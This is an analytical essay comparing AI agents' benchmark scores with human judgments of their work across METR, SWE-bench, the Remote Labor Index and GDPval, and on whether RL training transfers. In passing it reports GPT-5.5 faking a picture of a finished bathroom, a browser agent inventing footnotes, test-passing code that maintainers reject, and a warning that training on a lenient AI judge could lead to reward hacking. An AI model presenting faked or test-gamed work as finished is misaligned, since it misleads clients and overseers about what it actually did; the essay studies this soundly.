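His estimate relies partly on the two software projects from his trials, each of which he thought would take people roughly 3 to 30 years. The AI's 3 to 12 months of useful progress was therefore only part of the work. Both programs had poor code. One matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features, and the other was probably worse than the best free alternative.

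The AI also had some help from Greenblatt, who spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse on other projects. He had to remind the AI of its priorities, tell it to clean up its code and push it to continue when it thought it was finished. A person who knew little about the project could often see the AI's mistakes. They didn't ruin the work because the AI could keep testing and fixing it.

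Redwood Research also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, so it is easy to test by compiling existing programs and seeing whether they work. One reader replied that Claude had implemented only the easier parts and that its compiler was over 100,000 times slower than an established one. If so, the tests that guided Claude evidently didn't reward speed enough. A model can complete a very large checkable project and still do badly on whatever the tests leave out.

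Claude Opus 4.7's copy of gotree in MirrorCode is equivalent to 80 to 680 hours of an engineer's work, at 40 hours a week. That is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. Developers have also used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. In both cases, the existing program shows what the new one should do.

These cases show that models can do some work that takes people weeks. Length may still matter for checkable work, since every model failed on MirrorCode's most complex programs, which come with the same kind of tests as gotree. The projects are also not a random sample. Greenblatt chose his own, and a failed attempt to write a compiler would probably have attracted much less attention.

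Easy scoring can't explain the 20-fold difference between METR's suite and Greenblatt's projects, because METR's tasks are scored automatically too. Greenblatt attributes most of the gap to how easily the model can check its own work and improve it in small steps, and to the unsolved tasks in METR's suite not being typical software engineering. He thinks better scaffolds would help on METR's tasks but wouldn't close most of the gap.

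### Work that divides among many people

Others think these projects are long only when all the work is added together. In a reply to Greenblatt, one commenter proposed instead measuring a project by the smallest T for which a company could finish it if it could hire as many people as it liked, but each person could work on it for only T hours.

For the copy of an existing program with ready-made tests, T might be a few days. A newcomer could choose one failing test, look at what the original program does, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The next newcomer could do the same. Searching a program for security holes also divides easily, because people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. The commenter therefore thought the real horizon on Greenblatt's projects might be a few days or a week, not months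 or a year.

METR makes the same distinction when it chooses tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this standard, the gotree project might count as shorter than 2 to 17 weeks, depending on how much each part required understanding the others.

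This explanation also fits the faults in the finished programs. A large team of newcomers, each making a small improvement, would introduce many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover and leave code that is hard to maintain. The commenter thought AI systems were failing in roughly this way.

Greenblatt mostly agreed, and said it was reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days by this measure. But he pointed out that a horizon of a given length would then be more significant, because an AI that could do anything a relay of people could do in one-week turns might speed up AI research a great deal, even if the relay needed far more working hours in total. He also thought the comparison with a relay of people was misleading, because AI systems are unusually good at picking up a project from written notes.

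The two explanations lead to different predictions about projects that are easy to test but hard to divide, which may include programs built around difficult algorithms. If ease of checking matters most, models should soon do well on these projects too, but if ease of division matters most, their horizon should stay much closer to METR's figures. Nobody seems to have compared easily tested projects of equal length that differ in how easily they can be divided.

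### What else changes as tasks get longer

The *5 Hypotheses* essay suggests several reasons why models do worse on long tasks:

- Long tasks have vaguer goals and require more judgment.
- They require specialised expertise that the model may lack.
- They have more steps, and so more chances for a random mistake.
- They lead to long sequences of the model's own work, which are unlike its training data, and an early mistake may make further mistakes more likely.
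- They require the model to manage time, computing power and other resources.

Only the point about vague goals and judgment is mainly about how hard the work is to check. A short function has an obvious purpose and takes minutes to test. An eight-hour programming task involves design choices, and a month-long one may include finding out what a client wants and writing code that others can maintain.

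The other four could make even a perfectly checkable task difficult. The author doubts that missing expertise explains much of METR's results, because models know a lot about the relevant subjects. The author thinks difficulty managing time and resources is a neglected explanation. In an eight-hour machine learning experiment, a model has to decide how long to pursue each approach, but models often misjudge how long things take or persist with an approach that isn't working. In Greenblatt's trial with an AI research problem, the AI similarly wasted much of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

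Memory may matter too, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Greenblatt finds that the scaffold becomes important when a task would fill at least a third of that window, which suggests that length causes some trouble even when the work is easy to check. The author wrote the list very quickly and did no experiments to compare its explanations, so it's more useful as a guide to what needs testing than as evidence for any of them.

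METR has looked at some of this in its own data by rating tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble untidy real work. Its researchers acknowledge that their tasks are too tidy in several ways, and Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. The tasks don't involve other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

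AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's suite, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones, according to a discussion of the paper under *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. If that also holds for much messier work, models are behind on such work by a roughly fixed number of years. A participant in the discussion considered this weak evidence, because even the messiest tasks in the suite aren't very messy.

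OpenAI's internal figures also don't fit a simple rule that agents do best on the tasks that are easiest to check. From August to October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In a finer breakdown, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. A program can test software much more easily than it can judge a message to colleagues, so the rule would predict nearly the opposite order.

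The messages may have been shorter, or OpenAI may have required less of them. But success differs by up to 54 percentage points between kinds of work, and by 11 between two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. Whatever causes the larger difference seems to affect success more than doubling a task's length does.

### The long tasks that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks seldom include work that is hard to check. A larger share of long work than of short work is probably hard to check, so a benchmark may give a good picture of one-hour work but a very incomplete one of month-long work.

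To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 90% of one-hour tasks are checkable but only 30% of forty-hour tasks are. Suppose also that a model succeeds on 80% of checkable tasks and 20% of uncheckable ones, whatever their length.

| | All work | Checkable work only |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 74% | 80% |
| Forty-hour tasks | 38% | 80% |

Length has no effect in this example, but success across all the work still falls by half as tasks get longer, so an observer might blame length. A benchmark would show no decline, and someone who looked only at it would expect the model to do twice as well on forty-hour tasks as it really does.

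*The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives another reason to expect checkable problems to be easier. To write an exact test for a solution, people must already know what a solution looks like, so the answer is often close to existing knowledge. The essay allows for exceptions, such as famous open problems in mathematics. Companies can also train AI on checkable problems, which is central to the training-signal view. If this argument is right, benchmarks overestimate how well AI does on other tasks, and the overestimate grows as tasks become harder for a program to score.

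Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths, at the same success rate, that are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

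Much of that difference may come from how people measure length. An expert who knows a project can be as much as ten times faster than the capable newcomers METR pays, so the same task can count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour inside a company. Dividing the 33 by ten leaves a factor of about three. Greenblatt had earlier guessed that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, although his guess was about the 50% horizon.

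Greenblatt and Naam disagree about the trend. In the spring, Greenblatt thought the gap wasn't growing quickly. By November, Naam thought it was growing every month. If Naam is right, progress on benchmarks is becoming a worse guide to progress at work. But he compares the companies' figures with extrapolated rather than measured horizons, so part of the growth could come from errors in the extrapolation.

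### Whether length measures difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can measure every kind of difficulty on one scale. A task may be hard because it takes a lot of digging, a lot of calculation, a talent for persuasion or an idea that nobody has had. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Measured by time alone, Amundsen's achievement would be three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. The essay also notes that nobody would describe what was special about Isaac Newton as a long time horizon.

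The length of a task also depends on who does it. A chess grandmaster may see in seconds a move that a beginner wouldn't find in a week. METR reduces this problem by timing people with relevant expertise, but can't remove it for tasks where one person has seen the trick before and another hasn't. A single time horizon can't describe a chess program, which finds moves that no person would find in any amount of time but can't do a one-minute task in another field.

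Defenders of the time horizon reply that it doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Within METR's suite, the time a task takes humans predicts whether models complete it, and the trend has been fairly regular for years. One commenter compared it to scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power. Those laws are useful although nobody derived them from first principles. METR has also found that time horizons grow exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differ between fields.

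This is a good defence of the horizon as a way to track progress on one type of task. It doesn't explain what stops a model on a particular project, because length is related to many other things. METR itself expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How to separate length from checkability

An experiment would have to vary length and checkability independently. Researchers could choose software projects that take people 1, 8, 40 and 160 hours and give models two versions of each. Both versions would have the same instructions, but only one would let the model run a reliable set of tests at any time. The same hidden tests would score both at the end. The programs' correct output would have to follow from the instructions but be laborious to work out, because otherwise the model could easily write good tests for itself.

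If length is the obstacle, the models' success rate should fall as projects get longer, by about the same amount with or without tests. If difficulty of checking is the obstacle, the models should do worse without tests even on one-hour projects, and length should make little difference when they have tests.

The result could also be that length and difficulty of checking make each other worse. In the earlier 100-step example, testing each step raised the chance of success from 0.6% to 59%. With only 10 steps, the same tests would raise it from 60% to 95%. The obstacle in this case is uncorrected errors building up, which requires both a long project and a lack of checks. Such a result would explain why models can do weeks' worth of human work on one program and still fail at a much shorter job that they can't test.

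The researchers could also test whether the projects are just easy to divide by giving them to relays of engineers, each of whom would work for one day and leave only written notes for the next. If the relays succeeded and failed on the same projects as the models, that would support the idea that easy division explains the long horizons.

This design would test only how much checks help a model while it works, not how scores in training affect it. The researchers would also need expert graders for work that has no hidden tests, such as research plans.

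Measuring how long people take would be expensive. One attempt at each of twenty 160-hour projects would take 3,200 hours and cost $320,000 at $100 an hour. One attempt per project would also give only a rough idea of how long each usually takes.

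## How the systems do when people judge the finished work

Expert graders are expensive, but several groups have paid them to judge work by AI systems. The results vary widely, even for a single model. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. On the Remote Labor Index, it met that standard on 6.3% of projects.

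### Code that passes its tests

Even for small software repairs, the results of automatic tests can differ from people's judgments. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects. A model succeeds on a problem if its repair passes the tests for that problem. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the program.

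In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet (second half of 2025). The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

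The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, although on average they rated them about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Some rejections therefore reflect disagreement about finishing touches. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% rate becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts, or a little over 30% after the adjustment.

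Dividing by 68% corrects for good changes that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad ones that they wrongly accept. If 40% of a model's changes deserved merging, and maintainers accepted 68% of those and 10% of the rest, they would accept about 33% in all. The adjustment would raise that to 49%, which is above the correct 40%. The true difference may therefore be larger than 24 points. The unadjusted difference is 34.9 points.

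The maintainers rejected some code that had passed the tests because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. They rejected other code because it fixed the reported problem but broke another part of the program, or because it didn't solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code didn't do its main job. Claude 4 Opus often wrote working code of poor quality where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

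METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. They had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the code after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints about quality and standards. The study favoured the models in one way, because maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they normally expect developers to supply.

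The repairs were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. In an earlier comparison, from August 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's code on 18 much harder tasks, where the human versions changed more than 500 lines on average. The later study is more reliable because it used real maintainers, more models and a human baseline, but it doesn't show how often maintainers would accept large changes.

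Tests can also reject good code. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests, and checked this assumption on 31 failed changes for 27 problems. It found a valid repair for only one problem. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results. But with so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and if maintainers merged that share of all failed attempts, the 24-point difference would shrink by about half.

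### Freelance projects

A project in the Remote Labor Index takes more work than a 17-line repair. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. To build the index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. They left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result.

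The researchers first tried grading the work with detailed checklists. An AI's design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators to judge each piece as a whole. Each evaluator has up to 20 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would reject the AI's work, or it is as good as the professional's or better. Unlike METR's maintainers, the evaluators know which version a person made.

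The evaluators' 94.4% agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators chose the better of two AI versions or called a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But they seldom contradicted each other outright. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked all the work that evaluators had accepted, which makes undeserved successes less likely but doesn't catch good work that evaluators rejected.

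The best result has risen steeply since October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* announced 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026, and the centre now gives 15.8%. The setup changed along with the models:

| System | Setup | Accepted work | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | Original | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved in-house scaffold | 3.75% | 9 |
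| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Brand and Burnham report that in the first tests, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. The Center for AI Safety also added a second AI agent to criticise the work, because agents tend to overrate their own. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The centre reports that adding the critic improved the results.

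The centre's published results don't include an older model in the new setup, so nobody can tell exactly how much the setup contributed. But in the July results, Fable 5 succeeded on 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, and both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same additions. That difference is more than half of the 32-project rise in the record since launch. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but the centre raised it because the model costs more to run. Chance would produce an 18-project difference only about once in a hundred such comparisons, whereas the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance.

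For the other 14 projects, the effects of better models are hard to separate from those of better setups. Opus 4.5 had longer time limits and more software but still succeeded on only nine projects, so those changes were not enough by themselves.

Fable 5 still ranked first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* on 23 July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so 15.8% may no longer be the best AI result.

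### What goes wrong in the projects

When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the first six systems, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's work, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some work had several of these faults. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or floor plans didn't match the client's sketches.

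The few successes were mostly in audio editing, images such as logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts. Models can complete these tasks mainly by writing text or code, or by calling an AI image generator.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the systems' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites. A model can test a calculation, but to find a fault in a building plan it may have to open a 3D program, rotate the building and notice that a wall is in the wrong place. A fault that a person can see at once can therefore be hard for a model to find. The explanation fits Greenblatt's experience that models do much better when they can check their work as they go.

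Newer systems make subtler mistakes, but still make serious ones. For one client, the systems had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of the finished room, although its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The centre chose three pieces by Fable 5 as examples and judged that a client would have accepted none of them.

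Length doesn't explain which projects fail. When the centre grouped projects by how long they had taken professionals, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Systems can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is further evidence that the relationship METR found between human time and success holds for software but not for work in general.

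### An AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow, so the centre tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened both versions of the work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The centre set its strictness so that it accepted about 3% of the work by four earlier systems, which matched the human verdicts. It then tried the judge on newer models:

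| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the systems almost correctly but exaggerated the improvement. By its grades, success rose almost sixfold from the earlier systems to Opus 4.8, when the actual increase was about 2.5-fold. A judge has to inspect the 3D model to notice that GPT-5.5's picture is fake, and AI judges are bad at using the software for the same reasons as the systems they grade.

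The critic in the new setup may have made this worse. If an agent revises its work until one AI system approves it, the result is more likely to get a good rating from another AI system than from a client. The centre didn't test this explanation.

These results matter for the view that training scores explain the gap, because developers increasingly use AI judges to score hard-to-check work. A judge that can rank attempts correctly may be good enough for training, since the method in DeepSeek-R1 rewards an attempt for being better than the rest of its group. But the centre tested how well its judge ranked whole systems, which is easier than ranking eight attempts at the same project. Training on the judge's verdicts could also lead to reward hacking.

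### Why GDPval scores are higher

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and either choose the one they prefer or call a tie. The published score usually counts wins and ties together.

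The best GDPval score in February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, lower than GPT-5.5 even though it uses more computing power, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. OpenAI left GDPval out of its September results for GPT-6 Astra.

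Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor made from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them to be hard for AI | Mostly real freelance jobs |
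| Usual result | Text and office files | Text | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Information in the task | Only what is needed | Much that is irrelevant | Only what is needed |
| Judge | Experts | An AI with a rubric | Trained evaluators |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model clear instructions and all the necessary files, so that help can't explain why models do so much better on GDPval. It probably makes both scores higher than a model would achieve in an ordinary job, where it would have to find the right files, ask what the client wants and follow company policy.

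Brand and Burnham think the index's scores are low because its projects are longer and the models are weak with images, sound and video. The weakness with media seems more important, because success within the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. The index's successful projects also include reports and data charts, which resemble GDPval's tasks. A system that writes and searches well but can't use 3D software would do well on GDPval and badly on the index.

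APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, but scores on it were less than half of those on GDPval. Part of the reason may be its deliberately messy folders, which contain duplicates and half-finished work from other projects. But its makers also used AI to make the tasks harder, and work that an expert would like may fail a strict rubric. The tests differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the mess.

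Some features of GDPval may also raise its scores. About 5% of the tasks would have required a person to predict events that have since happened, so a model with web access can look up the outcome. Experts may also be swayed by polish, and in the bathroom project the fake picture was the more polished part. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how experts are encouraged to judge the work as a customer who has to use it would, rather than by how polished it looks.

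### Trying to use the results

Asking whether a client would accept the work is still a substitute for putting it to use. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI gave AI systems three tasks from his own job to see whether he would use what they produced. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get each task done but could not use any of the results, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

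He first asked Claude Code to use the research paper and the original web page to rebuild a page where visitors can run an economic model with more than forty parameters. The new page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and it lacked the feature for comparing scenarios. Claude could in principle have checked its numbers against the original page, so it failed at work that was at least partly checkable.

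Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote an article about how well forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. The researcher supplied the topic, the data and earlier articles as style examples. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and offered unsupported explanations. He then gave about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some faults but introduced others, and the researcher decided it would be easier to start again.

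How much feedback helps probably depends on the kind of work. METR notes that its models had no chance to revise. Revision would probably have made more of their repairs acceptable, because a maintainer's comment about style or a bug is usually specific and the changes are short. The article, however, had many small faults spread throughout the text, and correcting one could create another.

The last task was to copy a finished article into two websites, a tedious job that takes the researcher about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste from one browser tab to another. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to one of the sites but invented the footnotes. The task requires no judgment and anyone can check the result, so the systems failed because they were bad at using a screen and a mouse, not because of unclear goals or poor taste. The researcher cites METR's finding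 that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures.

This weakness may have shrunk quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The test gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't show how often Astra would get an article onto a website with every footnote right.

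The researcher thought AI had a 10% chance of completing the web page or the copying by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of writing the article to his satisfaction. He expected the odds to reach 50% in late 2027 for the page, mid-2028 for the copying and around the start of 2029 for the article. He chose three tasks that he expected to be difficult for AI and judged the results himself, knowing that AI had produced them, so his experience is more an example than a measurement.

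### Faults in the model and faults in the arrangements around it

Poor results don't always mean that an AI model lacks ability. Invented footnotes, a misshapen 3D model and code that doesn't fix the reported problem are the AI's faults, because it had what it needed to do better. But a new employee would also write code that ignores a project's unwritten conventions until a colleague explained them, and the AI models in METR's study had no colleague to ask.

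Another fault in the test setup was missing software. The index's early tests ran on Linux, where Photoshop and some other professional design programs don't work, so models had to use free alternatives. For video, some models had to rely on a separate AI model that often garbled text, which is a serious flaw in work such as advertisements.

Organisations also have to decide whether an unreliable system is worth trying. If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150 budget, a client would spend about $950 on AI for each acceptable result, more than the $633 average price of the freelance work. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a client can save money by giving the AI only the kinds of project it does well. But someone still has to check the results, and a real client has no professional version to compare them with.

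METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. The developers may have spent some of the extra time reading and repairing code that passes tests but isn't good enough. Brand and Burnham expect planning, delegating and checking to take up more of people's time as AI does more of the rest. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The extra hours could come from checking, but clients may also be using AI to attempt bigger projects.

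An experiment could measure how much of the gap METR found comes from the conditions the models worked under. Researchers would give current models each project's written standards and one round of comments from a maintainer, then ask a different maintainer to judge the result. If most of the gap disappeared, better instructions and ordinary review would be enough to close most of it. If the models still submitted code that broke other parts of the program, the problem would be in the models themselves.

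### Whether the gap is shrinking

People accept more of the AI's work than they did a year ago, but acceptance may not be catching up with automatic scores. In METR's study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean a growing gap. But the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's problems, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR considers the result weak evidence.

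Even a reliable trend in the percentage-point gap between the pass rate and the merge rate would be hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the problems and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on about 66%. If maintainers would merge half of the test-passing code from each, the gap would grow from 16 points to 33, even though the passing code was no worse. The share of test-passing code that maintainers accept is a better measure of whether tests are becoming more or less misleading. METR's breakdown of the rejections doesn't show steady improvement in that share. Code quality got better from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but Claude 4 Opus had produced a lot of code that passed the tests and was rejected only for its quality.

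The newest model in the study was about a year old by autumn 2026. Models have since become much better at software, so these data don't show whether maintainers would now accept most of what passes.

If experts' preferences on GDPval are a fair guide to usefulness, little of the gap remains on office tasks with clear instructions. On more specialised work, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results in OpenAI's internal tests. It scored 50.0% on design tasks, compared with 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 40.9% on data science tasks, compared with 30.5% for Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain who judges the results or what counts as success when reporting these scores.

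The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI is catching up on work that only people can judge. The top score has risen more than sixfold in less than a year, and the three newest models all beat every earlier one. However, much of this evidence depends on Fable 5. Without it, the best result would have risen from 6 projects to 20, while the time limit rose from one hour to 24.

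## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check?

Newer models complete more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than older ones did, but the scores don't show why. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar projects, or training on mathematics and code may have made them better at work in general. If training on checkable tasks also improves other kinds of work, developers can keep adding such tasks and expect better plans, essays and research. If it doesn't, they will need a way to score each new kind of work.

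### What could carry over

A model that learns to prove theorems might also get better at choosing research projects, because both require careful thought. Dario Amodei expects this kind of broad transfer as developers train models on more types of task. Or the model might improve only at proving theorems. Between these extremes, it might apply working habits such as planning and correcting mistakes to other work, without learning to judge which problems are worth the effort.

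Habits like checking its work could be enough to make a model much better at long work, where uncorrected errors build up. But a model can fix only the errors it detects, so checking would help much more with the arithmetic in a business plan than with choosing which business to start.

A common argument for narrow transfer in debates about AI forecasts is that models have two levels of ability. Pretraining gives them a modest ability to handle almost anything. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then makes them very strong at the topics it covers, but they fall back to the pretraining level when a task is unfamiliar enough. If so, developers would have to build training tasks for one topic after another.

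Others think this view underrates reinforcement learning. They argue that pretraining supplies most of the components of intelligence but combines them in ways suited to predicting text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to use the same components to reach a goal, which should also help with tasks it has never practised.

Ryan Greenblatt's impression that judgment carries over poorly between fields is closer to the narrow view. He sees the problem even within programming, which developers train models on heavily. In his Redwood Research post, he describes poor judgment about software design as a major limit on code quality, even in projects with very precise instructions. Practice at passing tests evidently hasn't taught the models enough about good design. He is more hopeful about another kind of transfer. Developers can't let every training attempt use as much computing power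 as a real research project, but he thinks a model might learn to manage experiments that need a lot of computing power by practising on ones that need less.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

How far a skill can carry over depends partly on what the training adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They let each model attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It shows which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, shows how reliably the model solves them.

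The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

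A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With 128 attempts per problem, it will almost certainly solve all ten. Training then raises its chance to 80% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 56%, but it can now solve only seven problems, no matter how many attempts it gets.

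Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained model answered 25 of these problems correctly and gave at least one valid argument for 24. The trained model also answered 25 correctly and gave valid arguments for 23. On a harder competition, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

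*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to problems that the model never solves in training, which would teach it the most but produce no reward. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks. It also proposes a sensible test for any such method, which is whether the model can solve problems it previously couldn't, given the same large number of attempts.

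Yue and colleagues found one method that did widen a model's range, training it on a stronger model's written solutions. A small model trained this way beat its original version however many attempts both were given. The researchers tested models that were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

For hard-to-check work, more reliable performance may matter more than a wider range of abilities. A programmer with a test suite can run 128 attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who wants a business plan would have to read all 128. Training that made good plans more likely on the first attempt would be very useful even if it added no new ability. Models also have plenty of room to improve in this way. On the researchers' own mathematics tests, the trained models' success rate on one attempt was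 more than 40 percentage points below the untrained model's success rate with 256 attempts.

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, those abilities come from pretraining. *llms are still mostly powered by imitative learning not rl* argues for this view, partly on the grounds that a model gets far less information per hour of computing from reinforcement learning than from imitation, though that information may be more useful.

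### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer, and another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
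|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation badly damaged some skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found the same difference between the two methods, but it also found only limited gains outside mathematics. Imitation can teach a small model mathematics that reinforcement learning alone would not, but it also makes the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

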